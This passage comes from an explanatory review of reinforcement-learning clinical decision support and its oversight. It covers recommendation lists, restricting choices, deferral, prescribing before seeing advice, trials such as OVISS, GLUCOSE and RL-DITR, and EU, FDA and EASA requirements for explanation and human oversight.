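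One option is to stop presenting a single dose as the answer. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician often gives several treatments similar values. In 2020, Shengpu Tang and colleagues proposed policies that return a set of near-equivalent treatments and leave the choice to the clinician. The simplest version lists every action whose Q-value is within a set margin of the best:

listed actions = all a with Q(s, a) ≥ highest Q-value in s − margin

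With a margin of 0.1 in the toy problem, the list for a stable patient contains waiting (9.04) and a small dose (8.95). A doctor who knows that this patient reacts badly to the drug could choose to wait without overruling the system. At low pressure, the list contains only the small dose.

The gap of 0.09 is misleadingly small, though, because a Q-value is the expected return if every later decision is the best one. If the doctor picks the small dose for a stable patient every time, the value of the stable state falls from 9.04 to 8.17, a loss of 0.87, which is almost ten times the gap. Patients who start with low pressure also face twice the risk of harm over six steps. In general, the total loss can reach the margin divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times the margin when the discount factor γ is 0.9. A more cautious designer can calculate the values as if the doctor always picks the worst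 action on the list, and remove actions until the result is acceptable.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried a related display that ranked five treatments by value and used colour to show how often doctors had given each one to similar patients. Several clinicians liked comparing options. They also rated these cases 1.08 points harder, on a seven-point scale, than cases without AI, and agreed with the top recommendation about as often as before. One clinician dropped a plan to restart vasopressors partly because the chart showed that few doctors had done so. Others worried that the display would steer beginners towards common mistakes.

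A list gives people a reason to think about the choice, but these results do not show that it reduces overreliance. If every listed dose is wrong, a doctor who trusts the list will still choose a wrong dose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a similar tool, GridOptions, which offers power grid operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and is one of the first AI-based decision support tools used in a grid control room. Controlled experiments with grid operators are still scarce, so it is unclear whether operators compare the plans or take the first one.

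### Restricting the choice

A stricter design requires the person to choose from the list. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that rescales the Q-values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst 0. It permits the best action and any other that satisfies

scaled score + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here W is a small random bonus, and ε sets how much freedom the person has. When ε is 1, the person can do anything, and when it is close to 0, the AI in effect decides alone.

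The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the system fades out the tiles that the player may not choose. The AI was a neural network trained with Q-learning, and by itself it played much better than unaided people did.

People did best with ε at about 0.1. Their average reward was then 29.65 per cent higher than that of people with a free choice and 2.31 per cent higher than the AI's. Since the reward subtracts a point for every tile that catches fire, the first figure means they lost roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles. The gain over the AI was small, but it shows that people improved on the AI's choices when the system kept them from making their own worst ones.

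To find the right amount of freedom without testing every value of ε equally, Straitouri and colleagues use a search that narrows in stages:

1. Split the range of ε into two parts and play several games with the value in the middle of each.
2. Drop any part whose average result is well below the best.
3. Halve the remaining parts and repeat, with more games for each.

The researchers prove that the search approaches the best value as the number of games grows, because a small change in ε can change the average result only by a limited amount. With the game's settings, however, that limit is far larger than the greatest possible difference between two games, so they used a much lower limit in practice. They tested the search on recorded results, allowing it 30,000 games in one example. To run this search, a hospital would have to give different doctors different amounts of freedom over whole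 courses of treatment, and some patients would be worse off while it looked for the best setting.

Narrowing prevents one kind of overreliance, since nobody can follow advice to take an excluded action. But it also stops the person from rejecting the whole list. In the toy problem, because of the five lucky cases, the policy assigns a value of 10 to a large dose for a stable patient, 9.90 to waiting and 9.80 to a small dose. The scaled scores are 1, 0.48 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the system would permit only the large dose, which harms one patient in five, whereas a doctor given an ordinary recommendation could still choose to wait.

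The method therefore prevents people's mistakes when the AI's ranking is good, but forces them to follow the AI's mistakes when the ranking is bad. Straitouri and colleagues report average rewards but not how many errors of each kind occurred, and say that high-stakes uses would need added safety considerations. In medicine, those should include a way to override the list. Doctors who can override it whenever they like may do less well on average than the players did, but they can also protect a patient when the list is bad.

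### Leaving some decisions to the doctor

A system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low, which researchers call deferral. Straitouri and colleagues mention related work in which a person acts in some states and an AI in others. A simple rule for an advisory system is to defer when the two highest Q-values are close. With a cutoff of 0.5 for the gap between them, the toy system would advise on patients with low pressure, where the gap is 0.90, and leave stable patients, where it is 0.09, to the doctor.

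After the five lucky cases, the gap for stable patients is still only 0.10, so the rule would withhold the dangerous recommendation. This is partly luck, because the rule measures how close the options' estimated values are, not how much evidence supports them. It would allow an equally unsupported action with a higher estimated value. Requiring at least 20 records of the recommended action would catch the lack of evidence directly, but not errors from hidden confounding.

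Whether deferral reduces harm depends on how well doctors handle the deferred cases. Suppose a policy is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and doctors follow all its advice. The system then starts withholding advice in 20 cases, including 6 of the 10 it would get wrong. If doctors working alone are wrong in 20 per cent of those 20 cases, total errors fall from 10 to 8, with 4 from following bad advice and 4 from the doctors' own judgement. But cases that are difficult for the policy may also be difficult for people. If doctors are wrong in 30 per cent of the deferred cases, the total is 10 again, even though errors from overreliance have fallen from 10 to 4.

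Deferral also conflicts with how some clinicians use advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, three clinicians accepted or rejected recommendations as a whole, and they mostly accepted them when they felt unsure. A system that deferred in the same cases would withhold advice when these clinicians wanted it. It could instead display the available evidence, such as the number of similar patients and the outcome of each treatment, with a note that this is not enough for a recommendation.

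### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

The last approach changes only the order of events, so that the doctor enters a dose before seeing the recommendation and then confirms or revises the dose. Festor and colleagues used this order in the simulated ward, where doctors revised their prescription in 46 per cent of cases. Since every doctor prescribed first, the experiment does not show whether this order made them better at rejecting unsafe advice. Doses changed by a similar amount in the written cases, where doctors saw the advice from the start, but the patients, recommendations and measures differed too much for a fair comparison.

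The main advantage is that the doctor's first dose shows where the doctor and the policy disagree. Suppose again that doctors are wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the policy in 10, that their errors are independent, and that each case has only two options. They disagree in 26 cases, of which the doctor is wrong in 18 and the policy in 8. In 2 other cases they agree but are both wrong.

| What the doctor does about disagreements | Wrong decisions in 100 |
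|---|---|
| Always keeps the first choice | 20 |
| Always switches to the recommendation | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 15 |
| Always finds out who is right | 2 |

A doctor who never changes a first choice never over-relies on the advice, but makes twice as many errors as one who always follows it. Even settling disagreements at random is worse than following every recommendation. Asking doctors to choose before they see the recommendation therefore helps only if it leads them to investigate disagreements and they can tell which choice is right. An explanation would be most useful during that investigation, especially if it directly compares the doctor's dose with the recommended one.

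Checking a recommendation takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which concerns AI-assisted decisions in general, argues that the usual arrangement rewards overreliance even among perfectly rational people with complete information. In the example above, someone who spent time checking every recommendation would find nothing wrong nine times in ten. The paper reports that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. A hospital that paid doctors a fixed bonus for each recommendation they rejected could have the same problem.

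## Which systems have been tried in use, and what do regulators require?

None of the doctors in these experiments was treating a real patient, and few systems have been tried in real treatment. Frost and colleagues found three prospective trials among the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated.

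### When to start vasopressin

Septic shock is dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis. Doctors usually treat it first with norepinephrine and sometimes add vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

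The team trained and tuned the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They then tested it on records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table shows what happened in the outside hospitals and what the policy would have recommended.

| | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
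| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at that point, mmol per litre | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy had a higher estimated return than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's. Among the 628 Californian patients, however, the confidence interval for the policy's advantage ran from −48 to 129, so the policy may have been worse than the doctors there.

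Few patients had received the treatment the policy recommends. Of the 8,884 patients it would have started on vasopressin, about 6,500 never got the drug, and only 338 started it in the recommended hour. Even counting patients for whom both doctors and the policy avoided vasopressin, at most 8 per cent of the 10,217 patients were treated exactly as the policy recommends. The estimated benefit for the rest depends on how well the statistical adjustments work.

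Kalimouttou and colleagues tested those adjustments, and the mortality result lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward the same weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. An unrecorded cause could explain the whole association if it were linked to both survival and agreement with the policy by a factor of 1.46. The records omit the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

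One check favours the policy over routine early treatment, since giving everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began was not associated with lower mortality. But Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depended mainly on how ill patients were when they started the drug, rather than on the exact timing. If so, early treatment may look good partly because doctors gave it to less ill patients. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

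To explain the policy, the team calculated Shapley values whenever it recommended starting the drug. The most important inputs were the time since shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Doctors would recognise all four as relevant, but the ranking does not show that starting earlier helps. The policy also gives no dose and no advice on when to stop. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports plans to use the model in real clinical settings, but Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first require randomised trials.

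### Insulin after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a model that recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery. The researchers trained it on data from 5,228 patients, then tested it first on 920 patients from the same database and later on 649 from other hospitals.

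Its main safety feature is distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, while ordinary methods estimate only the average. Suppose one dose always earns a return of 1, and another earns 2 nine times in ten and −8 otherwise. Both average 1, so they have the same Q-value, but only the second risks a very bad result. A distributional method can detect that difference if the records contain enough bad results to learn from.

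The team trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best pessimistic estimate on the 920 test patients. Its estimated return for those patients was 0.0, against −1.29 for their doctors. At the other hospitals it was −0.63 against −1.02, so the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Some of that drop is expected because the team picked the best of 200 versions on the same test data, and some may reflect differences between hospitals.

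Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to write hourly doses for 20 patients, as a standard for judging the other doses. The endocrinologists could see the insulin each patient had received and the glucose levels that followed. The table shows how far the other doses were from theirs on average.

| Source of the doses | Same database, units | Other hospitals, units |
|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
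| Doctors who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensive care doctors, with hindsight | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive care doctors, with hindsight | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners, with hindsight | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE was significantly closer than the treating doctors, who also had to work without hindsight. Its differences from the other three groups could be due to chance. Two more senior doctors, who did not know the source of each set of doses, rated those from GLUCOSE at least as safe and effective as the human ones. These are opinions about 20 patients, none of whom received the recommended doses.

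Shapley values again gave a plausible ranking of inputs, led by recent glucose readings and signs of how ill the patient was. A hospital committee would learn more from the team's analysis of where doctors and GLUCOSE disagreed. The largest disagreements occurred at glucose levels of about 140 milligrams per decilitre, near the bottom of the recommended range for critically ill patients. In those cases doctors gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. At the other hospitals the figures were 6.7 and 1.6. The committee could use these results, unlike the ranking of inputs, to ask its own specialists whether patients at that level need so much insulin.

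### The AI Clinician on live data

A hospital can test a policy on current patients without risk by running it in shadow mode, which hides the advice from the doctors treating them. This shows whether the software works on live data and how often its advice looks dangerous, but not whether following the advice would help.

The AI Clinician's developers planned a study, XP1, in two groups of National Health Service hospitals in England. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion from January 2022. According to Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the study was to include 15 patients and compare the system's recommendations with what doctors did. Off-duty intensive care doctors would review the data.

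Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a follow-up study planned for February to June 2023. Dedicated computers would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. The study aimed to test whether this was feasible before a large randomised trial.

No results from either study appear to have been published by December 2026. According to the XP2 registry entry, XP1 tested safety and allowed the team to connect the software to live records, but the entry gives no figures. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and one copy of the registry now lists the study's status as unknown.

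Even complete results would provide little evidence about survival. The XP1 entry estimates that the system could cut deaths by a relative 10 per cent, and a trial would need thousands of patients to detect a fall of that size. The developers have added safeguards since 2018, including the training penalties for hazardous doses, and have tested explanations in a simulated ward. Eight years after the original paper, there is no published evidence on how patients fare when their doctors can see the advice.

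### An insulin policy that treated patients

The clearest example of prospective use is RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues built it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). It combines a patient model, which predicts how glucose will respond to insulin, with a policy trained through simulated interaction with that model. The system divides each day into seven steps, before and after each meal and at bedtime.

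Training minimises the sum of three terms:

loss = learning loss on recorded treatment + ε₁ × learning loss on simulated treatment + ε₂ × difference from the doctors' doses

The last term is the main safeguard in training because it draws the policy towards doses that doctors prescribed. Wang and colleagues write that it guarantees safe states, but it is only a penalty, and a large enough benefit predicted by the patient model can outweigh it. For patients in the internal test set, the model's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.13 millimoles per litre. A patient with a predicted level of 5.5, which is within the target range, could easily be below 3.9, the threshold for low glucose.

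The reward also discourages low glucose by giving any reading below 3.9 the worst possible score, −1. It therefore penalizes a slightly low reading as heavily as a life-threatening one, and does not steer the policy towards the milder error. As the last safeguard, the doctor can adopt or reject each recommendation.

Before the trial, endocrinologists reviewed 40 recommendations, then reviewed them again after at least two weeks of working with the system. The share they adopted rose by almost a third, to 77.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. The recommendations were the same both times, so the increase came from a change in the doctors, which could be either better understanding or early overreliance.

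In the trial, held in 2022, 16 patients received insulin under the system's guidance for up to five days. Doctors checked the doses twice a day and adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre between the first and last 24 hours. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below the range barely changed, at 1.2 and 1.3 per cent. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

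The trial had no control group, and the patients were in hospital, with standard meals and frequent insulin adjustments, so most would probably have improved anyway. When planning the trial, the team assumed that glucose would fall by 2.5 millimoles per litre if clinicians optimised the insulin themselves, and it fell by exactly that much with the system. The absence of severe events is also limited evidence of safety. If each patient had a 10 per cent risk of a severe event, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that none of the 16 patients had one.

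The system can show a plan for the next day with predicted glucose levels as an explanation. Doctors rated the interface 4.57 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.29 for safety. The trial included no deliberately wrong doses, so it did not test whether the forecasts helped doctors spot errors.

### The randomised trial of a different system

A larger trial from the same hospital department does not appear to have tested reinforcement learning, though it is easy to mistake for one that did. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior endocrinologists. For details of the system, they cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023),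 which compares machine learning models trained on records of insulin treatment. It reports that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, performed best, and does not describe reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the system only as driven by machine learning.

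Over five days in the trial, patients spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6 per cent under the endocrinologists. The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance that the system would count as non-inferior if it was less than 6 points worse, which is about 86 minutes a day. It met that criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors.

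Chen and colleagues had earlier tried their XGBoost system on 23 patients without a control group. Average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 millimoles per litre over a week, a larger drop than with RL-DITR. The patients and the length of treatment differed, so this does not show that XGBoost is the better method. But since glucose fell this much without reinforcement learning, a similar fall in a study with no control group is not evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

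Doctors in the randomised trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the trial was a good test of the doses but a poor test of human oversight. Both trials excluded patients with acute complications of diabetes or planned surgery. A policy for septic shock would have to work for much less stable patients, whose doctors might have little time to check its recommendations.

### Cooling systems, power grids and air traffic

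Outside medicine, the best-documented use is in cooling, and it began as decision support. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, which operators checked and applied by hand. The operators found this took too much effort, so in 2018 the companies let the software control the cooling directly, under human supervision.

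The automated version read data from the cooling system every five minutes and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. It discarded actions if it was uncertain about their predicted effects. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits. Both the local system and the operators could switch back to conventional control. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported live tests of reinforcement learning in the cooling systems of two commercial sites, with savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

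These safeguards rely on limits, checks and a reliable fallback, and none requires an operator to understand why the software chose a setting. That is reasonable for a cooling system, where engineers can measure a dangerous temperature and conventional control is a safe default, but doctors treating a patient in shock have no equivalent default.

Most work on power grids still uses simulators, although GridOptions has reached a real control room. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, uses simulated networks for all three. In a 2021 competition organised by RTE, the French grid operator, programs ran a simulated grid and had to warn an imaginary human operator when they predicted that they would fail, which is a practical form of deferral. The competition limited the number of alarms because an operator cannot respond to constant warnings.

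In air traffic control, the experiment by Westin and colleagues is still among the most informative. However, its controllers handled simulated traffic, so its results are more like those from the simulated ward than those from a trial in use.

### What the rules ask for

Regulators in Europe and the United States require different combinations of explanation and evidence, and none of the rules below requires a formal proof.

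| Rules | Explanation | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly | Risk management, testing and suitable accuracy and robustness |
| US rules for exempt clinical software | Enough for a clinician to review the basis of the advice independently | No review by the regulator before sale |
| US rules for medical devices | Depends on the device and its intended use | Depends on the device's risk, and can include clinical trials |
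| European aviation guidance | Suited to the user's task and the time available | Assurance of the data, training, system and human use |

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that recommends drug doses generally meets these conditions. Annex III of the Act separately lists AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk.

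Three articles cover most of what concerns decision support:

- **Article 13, transparency.** Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.
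- **Article 15, accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

Other articles require risk management, suitable training data and automatic logs. Investigators would need the logs after an accident. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation or require developers to show that an explanation is faithful, so a Shapley ranking, a decision tree or clear instructions could all contribute to compliance.

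These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The regulation moved the date for the systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical device law already applies and requires clinical evidence.

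Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. It therefore would not entitle a patient to an explanation of an insulin dose from an AI medical device, or a household to an explanation of why a grid operator cut its power.

RL-DITR comes closest to meeting the oversight requirement, because doctors could reject every dose. However, its developer would still have to address overreliance, and a high adoption rate does not show that doctors notice errors. OVISS would have more trouble with robustness, since its main result depended on the length of the time steps and the weights in the reward. A developer of GLUCOSE would have to explain why the system's estimated advantage was so much smaller at other hospitals. The published evidence on all three falls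 well short of what a hospital should want before routine use.

### The FDA and independent review

US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version, FDA (2026), on 29 January. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the exemption comes from a 2016 law with four criteria, and software must meet them all:

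1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from certain kinds of equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion requires an explanation. According to National Law Review, the software should provide relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown, so that clinicians can apply their own judgement. A list of important inputs alone is unlikely to be enough. To review a recommendation from OVISS, a doctor would also need to know that it is based on past records, that few patients received the recommended treatment, and that the records omit the source of infection.

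National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent a decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. The guidance still states in at least one place that software for time-critical decisions does not meet the third criterion. A policy that gives hourly advice on septic shock would therefore probably count as a device. An insulin system for stable patients has a better chance of exemption because a doctor can check a dose during a ward round, but software that analyses continuous glucose readings could fail the first criterion.

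Festor and colleagues point out a deeper difficulty with independent review. A system meant to improve on usual care will sometimes recommend treatment the doctor would not have chosen, and the doctor must then tell a better idea from a dangerous one. OVISS would recommend vasopressin for thousands of patients whose doctors never gave it. Doctors who judged this advice by current practice would reject much of it, but accepting it because the listed inputs seemed sensible would not really be reviewing it.

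Under the exemption, a good explanation also counts as a reason not to require the regulator's own safety review. But a rule can be easy to read and still be wrong, like the invented decision tree that advised against a life-saving drug because nobody had recorded severity. Software based on that tree might qualify for the exemption if it showed its logic and data clearly and met the other criteria.

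Software that fails any of the criteria can still reach the market as a medical device, which the FDA regulates according to its risk. Higher-risk devices need evidence that they are safe and effective. None of the medical reinforcement learning studies here includes a controlled comparison of patients treated with and without the system. The trial by Ying and colleagues does, so it is a better model for the evidence a developer would need, even though its system used a different kind of learning.

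### Aviation

Aviation has its own safety law, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to the products that law covers, including aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate requirements. Its main guidance, a concept paper from March 2024, sorts AI by how much authority it has. Software that helps a person choose an action is level 1, and systems that share tasks with people are level 2.

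The paper calls for explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. It also calls for developers to document the conditions in which the system may operate, check that the data cover those conditions, and test how the trained model behaves within them. Formal methods can provide some of the evidence for this, but developers can also rely on other kinds of testing. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study of how to apply formal methods to machine learning.

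The 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not yet reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications, which also concentrate on supervised and unsupervised learning. The Q-learning adviser that Westin and colleagues tested would therefore fall outside the detailed guidance, although its diagrams suit the explanation requirement well. Its developers would have to agree with the authorities on what evidence to provide, including evidence of how the policy behaves in traffic that was not in its training data and what controllers do when its advice is wrong.
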